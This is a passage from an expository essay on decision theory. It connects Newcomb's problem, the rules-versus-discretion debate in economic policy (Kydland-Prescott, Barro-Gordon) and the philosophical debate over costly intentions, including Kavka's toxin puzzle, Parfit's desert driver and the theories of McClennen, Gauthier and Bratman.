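Some of Gardner's readers drew this distinction between the two days themselves. They wrote that if the being predicted their choice after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to decide on one box so that it would notice, but that if it had predicted earlier, they would take both. A few hoped to decide on one box and then change their minds at the last minute, but Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

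The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how some philosophers have used the same split to reconcile the two camps. They hold that a person who expects to meet such a predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box. Cultivating it is rational under CDT because it causes the predictor to put the million in the box, but the later act of taking one box is still irrational. On this view, a two-boxer may have been wrong not to cultivate the disposition, but she makes no further mistake when she takes both boxes. The view is consistent, but it means that the disposition CDT recommends on the first day leads to an act that is irrational under CDT on the second.

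### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. If 100 people of each kind play the game and the predictor is 99% accurate, the one-boxers win $99 million in total and the two-boxers win $1.1 million. Everyone can foresee this result.

Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that a good predictor who richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", since he did not mean that the irrational choice causes the reward.

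His reply has some force, as the same 200 people show when the table separates them by what was in the box.

| | Million in the second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | 99 people with $1,000,000 each | 1 person with $0 |
| 100 two-boxers | 1 person with $1,001,000 | 99 people with $1,000 each |

In each column the two-boxers are $1,000 better off. The one-boxers have more in total because far more of them faced a full box. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, made the same objection. In his view, one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people, but the agent needs to compare what she herself would get from each choice.

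But this is convincing only if the right comparison holds the contents of the box fixed, which one-boxers dispute. One-boxers reason that if they take one box, they will be millionaires, while two-boxers reason that if they took only one, they would be $1,000 poorer than if they took both, and both statements are true. The comparison is harder to make when the predictor never errs, because every two-boxer then finds the box empty and every one-boxer finds it full, so nobody's winnings illustrate the extra $1,000. Defenders of CDT such as Howard Sobel hold that even then the one-boxer would have done better by taking both.

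Lewis asked whether one-boxers must at least agree that a predictor can make rational people poor. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. If it is taking both, then EDT recommends taking both for the same reason. If EDT ranks the two equally, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million, and taking both is better by the sure thousand. Each case contradicts its own assumption, so the story is inconsistent. A one-boxer can therefore consistently deny that the rational choice is ever the one she expects to leave her poor. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality*, a later defense of this view, also concludes that the argument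 does not settle whether CDT is right.

Lewis's proof concerns what the agent believes while the box is still closed. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe reminds the one-boxer Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. An agent who follows EDT and sees the million will take both boxes, since her choice is not evidence about money she can already see. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she gets $1,000, while someone who would have left the thousand behind gets $1 million. If ending up poorer refutes CDT in the closed-box game, it also refutes EDT in the transparent one. EDT is also time-inconsistent in the transparent game, because before the prediction its follower would pay to bind herself to taking one box. The taunt is therefore poor support for EDT, though it may still support a theory that tells agents to follow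 the best policy in both games.

The two-boxers' reply that the player never had a choice about the million also has a limit. It holds for a person who first hears of the game after the prediction, but not for someone who could have bound herself the day before and didn't. By CDT's own standard, failing to do so was a very expensive mistake. A person who knew about the game but had no way to bind herself falls between these cases, and philosophers still argue over whether a loss that comes only from an inability to bind oneself should count against a theory.

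### What people choose

Newcomb himself would have taken one box, according to Benford (2010), a physicist who worked with him and remembered him asking why anyone would fight a God-like being. Nozick tried the problem on friends and students and reported that nearly everyone found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). Of the first 148 of Gardner's readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, five proposed ways of cheating, and 17 thought the conditions or the predictor impossible.

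Professional philosophers lean the other way, towards taking both boxes. David Bourget and David Chalmers put the question to philosophy faculty in 2009 and repeated it in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. In 2009, 31% of 931 faculty members accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 21% towards one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives 39% and 31% among 1,071 respondents, leaving out those who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 2009 figures include people who did not know the problem, so the rise in both shares does not show that more philosophers have taken a side. Among those who took a side, about 60% chose two boxes in 2009, and about 61% did in 2020 at departments comparable to those in the earlier survey.

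Specialists are much less divided. Of the 48 decision theorists in the 2020 survey, 73% favored two boxes and 21% one. They have presumably thought hardest about the arguments, but they also learned the subject from a literature in which CDT is prominent, and people who find its reasoning attractive may be more likely to become decision theorists. The survey can't separate these explanations. Bourget and Chalmers say in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) that surveys can help show which views philosophers should take seriously, but they do not claim that surveys are a guide to the truth.

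Psychologists have tried to find out what people choose without such training. The first controlled study, by MacCrimmon and Larson in 1979, had only 19 participants, and 17 of them chose one box. Some may have thought that their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule this out in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from an existing database. The program was fictitious. Twenty-six (65%) took one box and 14 took both.

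Shafir and Tversky attributed the majority's choice to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something they know they can't. They connected it with a result from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. Many subjects competed when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Such people fail to work through each possibility in turn, as the dominance argument requires. But an agent who deliberately follows EDT would also take one box, so the choice by itself doesn't show a lapse in reasoning.

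Two newer experiments suggest that the majority can easily change. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, online participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine that had never been wrong in two million predictions had already transferred $1 million to their bank account if it had predicted they would refuse. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, the equivalent of taking one box. In the second, 61 of 92 took it.

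The experimenters had changed three things in the second version. They explained that the machine used information collected before the show. They asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants had to think about what would happen if the machine was wrong. They also recruited participants from a different website. The paper attributes most of the reversal to the extra questions, partly because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their program worked and still found a majority for one box. That is plausible, but the design can't confirm it because all three changes were made at once. Both experiments also excluded about 71% of the people recruited, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding, so the results describe an unusually careful minority.

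The same participants answered a question that bears on the difference between V and U. They imagined waking up unable to remember their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A two-boxer of Lewis's kind should hope to learn that she refused the thousand, because that would mean she is probably rich. In the second experiment, only 5 of the 61 two-boxers gave this answer. So most people who take both boxes do not seem to share the outlook of causal decision theorists, even though they make the same choice.

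None of this can show which choice is rational, and the experiments involved imaginary predictors and imaginary millions. They do show that agreement with "what most people would do" is little support for a theory, since a few changes to the procedure can reverse the majority. In the PhilPapers question and both online experiments, the predictor has already made the prediction. To find out whether ordinary two-boxers share CDT's time inconsistency, an experimenter would have to ask them a day before the prediction what they would pay to be bound to one-boxing.

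## Rules versus discretion in economic policy, 1977 to 1989

While philosophers argued over Newcomb's problem, economists met the same structure in government policy. In the early 1970s, many of them hoped to plan policy with optimal control theory, a mathematical method for choosing the best action at each moment given a system's current state. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out to show that this would work even if people have rational expectations. They soon saw that the resulting plans were not the best available, but they considered this a minor problem until Christopher Sims, another economist, criticized their analysis. In their 1977 paper, they concluded that control theory is the wrong tool for planning an economy. It works for a rocket, whose present course doesn't depend on how engineers will steer it later, but investors respond now to the taxes they expect in the future.

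Milton Friedman argued for fixed rules in 1948 because he thought governments know too little about how strongly and how soon their measures work. Kydland and Prescott assumed a policymaker who has this knowledge and whose aim every citizen shares. They found that this policymaker still does worse under discretion, choosing afresh in each period, than under a good binding rule.

### The effect that discretion leaves out

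Suppose there are two periods. The government chooses policy g₁ in the first and g₂ in the second, and citizens make decisions x₁ and x₂. Everyone agrees on the social objective, S(x₁, x₂, g₁, g₂). Citizens look ahead, so their first decision depends on both policies: x₁ = X₁(g₁, g₂). Their second decision depends on both policies and on their first decision: x₂ = X₂(x₁, g₁, g₂).

By the second period, x₁ is history. A government that chooses g₂ at that point picks the value at which

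∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂g₂) = 0.

The first term is the direct effect of a small change in the policy, and the second is its effect through what citizens do in the second period. A government that fixes g₂ at the start has to count one more effect, because citizens will take the policy into account when they make their first decision. Its condition is

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂g₂) + (∂X₁/∂g₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

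The added term is the effect of the expected policy on the earlier decision, multiplied by the social value of changing that decision. If either factor is zero, waiting does no harm. Otherwise, a government that waits until citizens have made their first decision will choose a different g₂, even though nothing else has changed.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and that the government will choose in the same way later. The name is a little misleading, since discretion produces the consistent policy, which is usually worse than following a rule. They stress that policymakers who follow the consistent policy are neither stupid nor evil.

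A government can also arrive at the consistent policy by repeatedly updating its estimates of how the economy behaves. Kydland and Prescott simulated this with a tax credit for business investment. The government estimates how firms invest, then calculates the best credit assuming they will keep behaving that way. Firms adapt to the new policy, the government concludes that the economy has changed, and it calculates again. In most of the simulations this process settled on the consistent policy, and each time Kydland and Prescott could find a simple rule that did better, typically by a substantial margin. In one case the first two rounds helped, but the economy ended up worse off than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the process never settled and the fluctuations grew with every round. These results depend on the numbers they put into the models, which they admitted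 were far from a tested theory of the business cycle.

### Flood plains and patents

In the flood-plain example, x₁ is the decision to build houses and g₂ is the decision to build levees. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 families would each gain $10,000 by living on the plain instead of elsewhere with levees, and would each lose $50,000 without them. The levees cost taxpayers $3 million. Once all the houses are built, levees turn the families' total loss of $5 million into a gain of $1 million, so a benevolent government will pay for them. The country ends up $2 million worse off than if nobody had built on the plain.

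No family could bring this about alone, because with these figures levees are worth building only for more than 50 families. Each family's decision therefore depends on what it expects both the other families and the government to do. Kydland and Prescott's wording reflects this, since their rational agent knows what the government will do if "he and others" build. A rule against levees, or a law against building houses on the flood plain, removes the danger no matter how many families are tempted to build.

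Patents follow the same pattern. Once somebody has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let every manufacturer copy it, because a patent only keeps the price up. A government that decided afresh each time would cancel every patent as soon as the inventor had finished the work, and people would stop inventing. Kydland and Prescott observed that hardly anyone takes this policy seriously. Economists instead ask how long patents should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of monopoly prices. They were therefore already comparing rules for patents, but for inflation and unemployment they still recommended whatever was best in the current situation.

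### A tax on capital that already exists

Taxing capital is harmful mainly because it discourages people from accumulating it. Once a factory is built, a tax on it still raises money but can no longer discourage anyone from building it. Chari (1988), in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, works through a small model of the government's temptation to tax existing capital, adapted from one that Stanley Fischer published in 1980.

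Each person in the model starts with some goods, which she can consume at once or store. Suppose she has 10 units and each unit she stores grows to 1.25. Later she also works, and each unit of work produces one unit of goods. The government must then raise 15 units per person, partly from stored goods and partly from wages. It wants to keep the tax on wages low because that tax discourages work.

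If the government can commit in advance, it taxes stored goods at 20%, the highest rate at which people are still willing to store, since it leaves them 10 of their 12.5 units. The tax raises 2.5, and the government has to raise the other 12.5 from wages. But if the government chooses its taxes after people have stored their goods, it will take all 12.5 and need only 2.5 from wages. People foresee this and consume everything at the start, so the government has to raise the full 15 from wages.

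To compare the outcomes, suppose that working l units is as unpleasant as losing l²/160 units of goods. The wage tax must then be 19.4% to raise 12.5, 3.2% to raise 2.5, and 25% to raise 15. Each person's welfare, in units of goods, is as follows.

| | People expect a 20% tax on capital and save | People expect a 100% tax and do not save |
|---|---|---|
| Government taxes capital at 20% | 36.0 | 32.5 |
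| Government taxes capital at 100% | 37.5 | 32.5 |

Everyone, including the people who lose their savings, does best when the government breaks its promise, so a benevolent government is tempted to break it. This is also why discretion yields 32.5 when a binding promise would have yielded 36.0.

The two figures in the right-hand column are equal because a low tax costs the government nothing when there is no capital to tax. But in Newcomb's problem, leaving the thousand behind costs $1,000 whether or not the million is there. The levy therefore resembles a promise to pay for something after receiving it, which the buyer is tempted to break only if the seller has already trusted it.

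If everyone saved, each person would end up with 37.5 instead of 32.5, even with savings taxed at 100%, but each person decides only for herself. If she expects the levy and saves, she loses her own 10 units, and her share of the resulting cut in wage taxes is too small to notice. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey 2003) gives two conditions for the problem: expectations about policy must affect what people do now, and what they do must affect others, as saving does here through wage taxes. Although households in such models have identical tastes and face identical choices, Stokey points out that they are not a team, because each would like the others to save.

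Kydland and Prescott saw the same temptation in the energy policy of their day. People who wanted to tax the "excessive" profits of oil companies argued, correctly, that the tax would not affect past investment. But companies that expected such taxes or price controls would explore less for oil. Kydland and Prescott also suggested that a majority of workers might rationally want a constitution that prevents them from seizing capitalists' wealth. If the owners of capital feel secure, they save more, and the larger capital stock raises wages.

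### Inflation that surprises nobody

Inflation was the example that most influenced central banks. Economists had noticed that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high, a relation called the Phillips curve, and many thought a government could choose the combination it liked best. By the 1970s there were newer theories in which only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. If firms and workers agree on wages expecting stable prices, and prices then rise, real wages fall and firms hire more workers. If they expect the rise in prices, they agree on higher wages, and employment does not increase.

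Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put this into a formula simple enough to solve by hand. The central bank chooses the inflation rate π after the public has formed its expectation πᵉ, and tries to minimize the loss

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ).

The first term is the cost of inflation, which rises at an increasing rate as inflation increases. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. Zero inflation can stand for whatever rate people like best, as Kydland and Prescott noted of their own version.

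The benefit b comes partly from employment. Income taxes and unemployment pay lead people to work less than would be best for society, so a policy that raises employment can help everyone. The benefit also comes from public finance, because unexpected inflation acts as a capital levy by reducing the real value of the money and government bonds that people already hold. Barro and Gordon calculated that with an American public debt of about $1 trillion in 1981, an extra 1% of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, roughly as much as it earned in a year from creating money. They were less sure about the cost a, because they thought economists had not explained very convincingly why the public regards inflation as so costly.

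A bank with discretion acts after πᵉ is fixed, so it chooses the π at which aπ − b = 0, which is π = b/a whatever the public expected. The public can do the same calculation and expects b/a, so there is no surprise, and the bank is left with the loss from inflation, b²/(2a).

Under a rule, the bank chooses actual and expected inflation together. Because the two are equal, the surprise term drops out, and the bank does best by setting π = 0, with a loss of zero. If the public trusts the rule and the bank breaks it, the best surprise is again b/a. The inflation adds b²/(2a) to the loss and the surprise subtracts b²/a, so the loss is −b²/(2a), a net gain. If the bank instead keeps inflation at zero when the public expected b/a, the surprise is negative. Wages are then too high for the prices that firms can charge, and the loss is b²/a.

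With a = 1, b = 2 and inflation in percent, the four results are these.

| Public expects | Bank delivers | Loss | Loss when a = 1 and b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b/a (a successful surprise) | −b²/(2a) | −2 |
| 0 | 0 (a rule the bank keeps) | 0 | 0 |
| b/a | b/a (discretion) | b²/(2a) | 2 |
| b/a | 0 (unexpected restraint) | b²/a | 4 |

Barro and Gordon rank a successful surprise first, the rule second and discretion third, and remark that attempting the surprise tends to produce the outcome under discretion. That outcome gets worse as surprises become more attractive. If a war doubles the government's need for revenue and b rises from 2 to 4, inflation under discretion doubles to 4% and the loss quadruples to 8, while the loss under the rule stays at zero.

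The model also shows the missing term in the two-period argument. A bank choosing in advance knows that the public will expect each extra point of inflation it plans. This rise in expected inflation adds b to the marginal cost of inflation, so the bank's condition is aπ − b + b = 0. Under discretion, the bank leaves out the last b.

### The central bank's two boxes

To compare this with Newcomb's problem, subtract each loss from 4, so that the worst outcome counts as 0.

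| | Public expects zero inflation | Public expects 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps inflation at zero | 4 | 0 |
| Bank inflates by 2% | 6 | 2 |

Zero inflation corresponds to one-boxing and 2% inflation to two-boxing. Inflating raises the bank's payoff by 2 whatever the public expects, just as taking both boxes gains a player $1,000 whatever the being predicted. The bank's payoff is 4 higher if the public expected zero inflation, whatever the bank does, just as a player is $1 million better off if the being predicted one box.

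Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, reports that Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982) linked Newcomb's problem to Kydland and Prescott's account of optimal policy. Their paper, *Rational expectations of government policy*, was apparently the first to make this connection in print. Broome (1989) gave a simpler version, in which the government decides whether to expand the money supply. An unexpected expansion raises employment, which is the best result. If the government doesn't expand and nobody expected it to, nothing changes. An expected expansion produces only inflation, and failing to expand when people expected it causes a recession, the worst result. This is the same ranking as in the table.

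In 1990, Broome returned to the example and explained how the two decision theories disagree about it, in a passage quoted in *Newcomb dilemma in development management* (Ziegler 2020). People will probably have predicted whatever the government does, so EDT favors not expanding. Dominance favors expanding, and Broome noted that most writers on time inconsistency had accepted this conclusion. Economists had been using causal decision theory for the later choice without regarding it as one of two possible theories.

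The required accuracy of the public's predictions depends on the payoffs. Ziegler gives the four outcomes values of 10, 9, 1 and 0 and lets the public be right 70% of the time. Under EDT, not expanding is then worth 6.3 and expanding is worth 3.7. In Barro and Gordon's model, the temptation is always exactly half the benefit of being trusted, whatever a and b are. By the formula from the Friday bonus case, the public therefore has to be right more than 75% of the time. At 70%, an EDT agent with only these two options would inflate.

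A real bank has more than two options, which makes the argument for a rule less sensitive to accuracy. Suppose the public's expectation rises by s points for each extra point of inflation the bank plans, where s is between 0 and 1. The best plan in advance is then π = (1 − s)b/a. If s is 0.4, as it would be with a 70% accurate public in the table, the bank should plan for 1.2% inflation, compared with the 2% it would choose under discretion. If the public has any foresight, the discretionary rate is too high. This supports Kydland and Prescott's remark that partial predictability is enough for their argument. They could not rely on full predictability, because they acknowledged that economists still disagreed about whether people's forecasts are rational and that one study of business expectations had found systematic errors.

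### How far the comparison holds

Unlike the being in Newcomb's problem, which has no stated reason to care about its predictions, the public has many. *Time-Consistent Policy*, a survey that the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1988, describes wage setters who forecast next period's prices to protect the buying power of their wages. They aren't rewarding the central bank when they settle for a small raise, or punishing it when they demand a large one. The bank faces the same four outcomes in the table whatever the forecasters' motives, as long as they commit themselves first and tend to be right.

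The table also stays the same when the public consists of millions of people, but their number rules out some solutions. The being could in principle bargain with the player, whereas nobody can promise the bank low wage demands on behalf of everyone who sets a wage. The public also can't agree to be surprised, even though everybody might gain from a surprise.

How people arrive at their forecasts matters much more. The economist Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib in 2016 that he would take both boxes if the predictor looked at genes, but would try to commit beforehand to taking one if it could read minds. The public in Barro and Gordon's model instead works out what the bank will have reason to do.

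A bank with discretion therefore can't hope to gain from a mistaken prediction, as a two-boxer sometimes does. It would choose 2% inflation even if everyone expected zero or 1%, so 2% is the only expectation its behavior would confirm, and it can't reach the outcomes in the left-hand column of the table. Weber cites Robert Sugden's related point, from 1991, that an agent can't simply treat other players' actions as lotteries with given odds. The accuracy p, which is stipulated in Newcomb's problem, here results from the players' reasoning.

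People who forecast policy from the policymaker's incentives will change their forecasts when they see those incentives change. Kydland and Prescott therefore wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a breach. They suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. People could then set most wages and prices knowing the policy, which would leave little room for a surprise. Later economists proposed handing the decision to a different kind of central banker.

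The game between a bank and the public also repeats. If a surprise this year makes people expect higher inflation next year, restraint has an ordinary causal benefit, and CDT may recommend it. Whether it does depends on how much the bank cares about later rounds and whether there is a last one, so Sumner's conclusion that one should always take only the second box in a repeated game is too strong. In Chari's models, a known final period brings the original problem back, as it does for the chain store facing twenty shopkeepers. A bank that holds back for fear of raising next year's expectations is not facing the choice in the table, which leaves out the later effects of its decision. The same would be true of a player who met Newcomb's being every year. Repetition therefore changes what a real central bank should do, but it isn't an objection to comparing the two one-shot problems.

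Ziegler reports a better objection to Broome's claim that the two decision theories disagree here, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed made in 2014. The public predicts the central bank from information that the bank also has. Once the bank has considered that information, its own decision gives it no further evidence about what the public expects, so EDT joins CDT in recommending that it expand the money supply. Assuming that the bank has all the public's information is a strong assumption, since outsiders may have noticed habits in a central banker that she hasn't noticed herself. But a bank can often check the public's expectations more directly, by running surveys or looking at wage agreements. *The Central Banking Beauty Contest* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) describes a model in which the bank and the markets each try to work out what the other believes, with varying accuracy. To the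 extent that the bank succeeds, its choice is like Newcomb's problem with the second box open, where EDT also recommends taking both boxes. The monetary example is therefore good evidence that CDT's time inconsistency occurs outside thought experiments, but much weaker evidence that a central bank could avoid inflation by adopting EDT.

*Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, an essay by an author with a background in macroeconomics, goes further and denies that the puzzle requires a new decision theory. It gives the same two answers as CDT, one for the time before the prediction and one for the moment of choice. It also suggests treating the predictor as another player. This fairly describes how economists handle the problem and explains why they saw no paradox. But one-boxers reject the answer for the moment of choice, which the essay defends with the usual causal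 argument. The economists' models likewise assume that even a policymaker who made a sincere promise last year has no more reason to carry it out today than one who never made it.

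## Whether a rational agent can intend to keep a costly promise, 1978 to 1998

While economists assumed that a past promise gives a policymaker no reason to act, philosophers debated a similar assumption, largely because of nuclear weapons. A government may want to threaten retaliation for a nuclear attack even if it would see no point in retaliating once attacked. Philosophers asked whether such a government could sincerely intend to retaliate. The same question arises when a person promises to return a favor that she must receive first.

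### Threats that a good person could not make

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff, so it must actually intend to carry out the threat. But if the attack came, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it. Kavka expected few real cases to fit this description exactly, since bluffing usually has some chance of working. He also assumed that when a catastrophe is at stake, the right act is the one with the best expected consequences, provided it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

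He drew three conclusions that he admitted sound absurd. The first is that it can be right to form an intention to do something wrong. Most intentions matter only because they lead to acts, but a deterrent intention also changes what other people do, and if it succeeds, the threatened act never happens.

The second is that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, although a vengeful person could. An agent who doesn't treat the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive for her isn't moral, and one who does but is still disposed to retaliate isn't rational. A rational and good agent can pledge to retaliate, but Kavka thought this amounts only to trying to form the intention.

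Third, it follows that a good person may have a duty to corrupt herself, perhaps through a program of re-education that leaves her willing to retaliate. Strategists had already suggested giving control of the weapons to a machine or to someone known to be vengeful, and Kavka pointed out that a person's later self could serve the same purpose. One objection was that a good person would probably fail to corrupt herself and should bluff instead. Kavka replied that she can attempt both. He added that a nation that is already vengeful might do wrong by reforming.

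### The toxin puzzle

These conclusions mix questions of morality with questions of rationality. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, removed the moral questions. A billionaire offers to pay an agent a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make her painfully ill for a day. A brain scanner, which she has every reason to trust, checks her intention at midnight. If she passes, the money is in her account by ten the next morning, and she may then change her mind about drinking. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring someone to punish her if she doesn't drink, having a hypnotist implant the intention, or making herself forget the facts.

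Kavka's argument that she will probably not get the money has five steps:

1. By the afternoon, the money will be in her account or it won't, and drinking cannot change that.
2. Drinking will make her ill, so she will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.
3. She is rational, so she will not drink.
4. She can work all of this out before midnight.
5. She cannot intend to do something that she knows she will have no reason to do and good reason not to do, so at midnight she does not intend to drink.

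She can't get around this by planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink.

The fifth step depends on what an intention is. Kavka held that it is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. If it were an inner command, she could issue it at midnight. He also held that reasons for acting limit what people can intend in much the same way that evidence limits what they can believe. A million dollars would give someone an excellent reason to want to believe that the earth is flat, but no evidence that it is. Philosophers accept this comparison to different degrees. Rudy-Hiller reports in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (2019) that they generally expect the puzzle to reveal some constraint on forming intentions, but disagree about what it is.

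The puzzle also separates whether an agent can form an intention from whether others will believe she has it, two questions that usually come together. When a chain store threatens a price war, game theorists ask whether the shopkeeper will believe it. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, a survey written for economists, points out that credibility is not an issue in Kavka's case because a reliable test detects any sincere intention, so the agent's only problem is forming one. Sugden still thought the puzzle was relevant to real threats and promises, since people reveal a good deal about their intentions through signals they can't fully control.

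### A driver in the desert

Derek Parfit described a more practical case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which his car has broken down in the desert at night. The only other driver nearby would take him home for a large reward, but he can't pay until he gets there. He is a hopeless liar, and he knows that he never does anything that will be worse for him. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can see this too, and leaves him in the desert.

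The driver is a predictor. The traveler has to pay only if she predicted that he would, because otherwise he never gets home. Let B be the value of the rescue, c the reward, and p the probability that the driver reads him correctly. A policy of paying is worth p(B − c), and a policy of refusing is worth (1 − p)B. Paying is the better policy ex ante when

p > B/(2B − c).

Suppose the rescue is worth $50,000 to him and the reward is $20,000. The threshold for the driver's accuracy is then 50/80, or 0.625. If she is right 80% of the time, paying has an expected value of $24,000 and refusing $10,000. At 60%, the figures are $18,000 and $20,000, so he would do better to be someone who refuses and hope that she misjudges him. If he had to bear the cost whether or not she rescued him, as with the Friday shift, the threshold would be 0.7.

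Once he is home, refusing to pay saves him $20,000 whatever p was. He can see that he is home, so refusing is no evidence that he is still in the desert. EDT therefore agrees with CDT that he should keep the money, just as the two theories agree when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The agent in the toxin puzzle can likewise check her bank balance before she decides whether to drink. If others read them accurately, followers of either theory will get neither the rescue nor the million.

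In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts a story from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better by harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops ripen first, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where nobody will care about his reputation. Once his neighbor has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. The neighbor knows this, so they harvest separately.

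Sugden traces such exchanges to Thomas Hobbes and treats them as a model of economic life in general, because one party usually has to perform first.

### Sophisticated, resolute and constrained agents

Philosophers proposed several ways to plan in such cases. They give different answers about what the agent should do once she has the benefit.

| Approach | Drink the toxin? | Pay the driver? | Result if others read intentions perfectly |
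|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | No | No | No million and no rescue |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Yes | Yes | A million and a day's illness; a rescue at the agreed price |
| Gauthier's constrained maximization | Yes | Yes | The same as for resolute choice |
| Bratman's planning theory | No | No | No million and no rescue |

Sophisticated choice is what Strotz called consistent planning. A sophisticated agent knows she won't drink the toxin, so she can't plan to drink it. She would pay for a commitment device if the contract allowed one.

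A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it. Edward McClennen developed this idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He judged a way of choosing by how well it serves the chooser's ends. A resolute agent doesn't reevaluate her plan unless something unforeseen happens, so she can intend to drink the toxin, and she drinks it when the afternoon comes.

Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, shows that sophisticated choice can leave an agent worse off even when nobody is predicting anything. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and the agent dislikes betting at unknown odds. In one version, with illustrative sums, she can bet now on a coin toss and a ball drawn from the urn. She receives $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin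 lands tails and the ball is yellow. Her chance of winning the $100 is one third, however many of the 60 balls are black.

Alternatively, she can wait for the coin to land and then choose a color. She gets $2 for certain if she picks black after heads or yellow after tails, but nothing extra if she picks red. Waiting and following the coin would leave her $1 better off in every case than betting now. But she foresees that after heads she would switch to red, because its odds are known and black's are not. She therefore bets now, while a resolute agent waits and follows the coin.

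McClennen described resolute choice as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. Jaffray asks why the later selves should cooperate, and suggests that sharing some interests and being unable to hide their intentions from one another helps them do so. This helps less in the toxin puzzle, where the agent's evening and afternoon selves want exactly the same things, but by the afternoon the money is already in the bank. Their shared interests then favor not drinking, so her reason to drink has to come from the plan itself.

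Gauthier's agent does reconsider an act she has sincerely committed herself to, but she compares how well she will do by going through with it to how well she would have done without the commitment. If going through with it is at least as good, she does it. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and she does whatever is best for her now. She drinks the toxin because being ill for a day with the million is better than never having got it. The traveler pays because he ends up $30,000 ahead of where he would have been in the desert. He couldn't sincerely offer $60,000 for the same ride, because he knows he would refuse to pay it.

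Under this rule, an agent must keep some bad bargains. Suppose she offers $100 for something that is worth at least that much to her, and later realizes that the seller would have taken $50. She still has to pay the $100. If she felt free to break any promise that turned out to be more generous than necessary, nobody would deal with her.

Gauthier defended drinking the toxin by comparing it with a more unpleasant way to get the money. Suppose the agent could convince the donor by having herself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth that will deliver the toxin at eight in the morning. She would gladly accept a miserable night on top of the illness. Making up her mind to drink would spare her that night, so Gauthier concluded that doing so must be rational too. The comparison shows how valuable the intention is, which Kavka never denied, but it doesn't show that the agent can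 form it, since the straps remove her later choice and making up her mind does not.

Michael Bratman's starting point was that people settle some questions in advance because they have little time to think and need to coordinate with others. Verbeek illustrates this with someone who plans to attend a conference and therefore doesn't consider going to a faculty meeting at the same time. She will normally rethink the plan only if she learns something new. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that leaving a plan alone out of habit can be rational if the habit has good consequences. He restricts this argument to avoid endorsing "rule-worship", or following a rule even where doing so serves no purpose.

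Bratman also held that nobody should form an intention if she already believes that she should rationally abandon it when the time comes. This principle can count against a plan to drink the toxin, even though the agent learns nothing new after making the plan. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, calls it the linking principle, and says that Bratman added a "no regret" condition in 1998 for sticking to a plan against a later preference. The agent must expect that at the end she would be glad to have stuck to the plan, and would regret it if she hadn't.

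This works well for temptation. Someone who resolves to stop after one glass of wine will want the second when it arrives, but will be glad the next morning that she refused it. The toxin drinker, by contrast, will have the million whether or not she drinks, and if she drinks she will regret it. By Bratman's test she should not drink, and by the linking principle she can't rationally intend to. The traveler should not pay, for the same reason.

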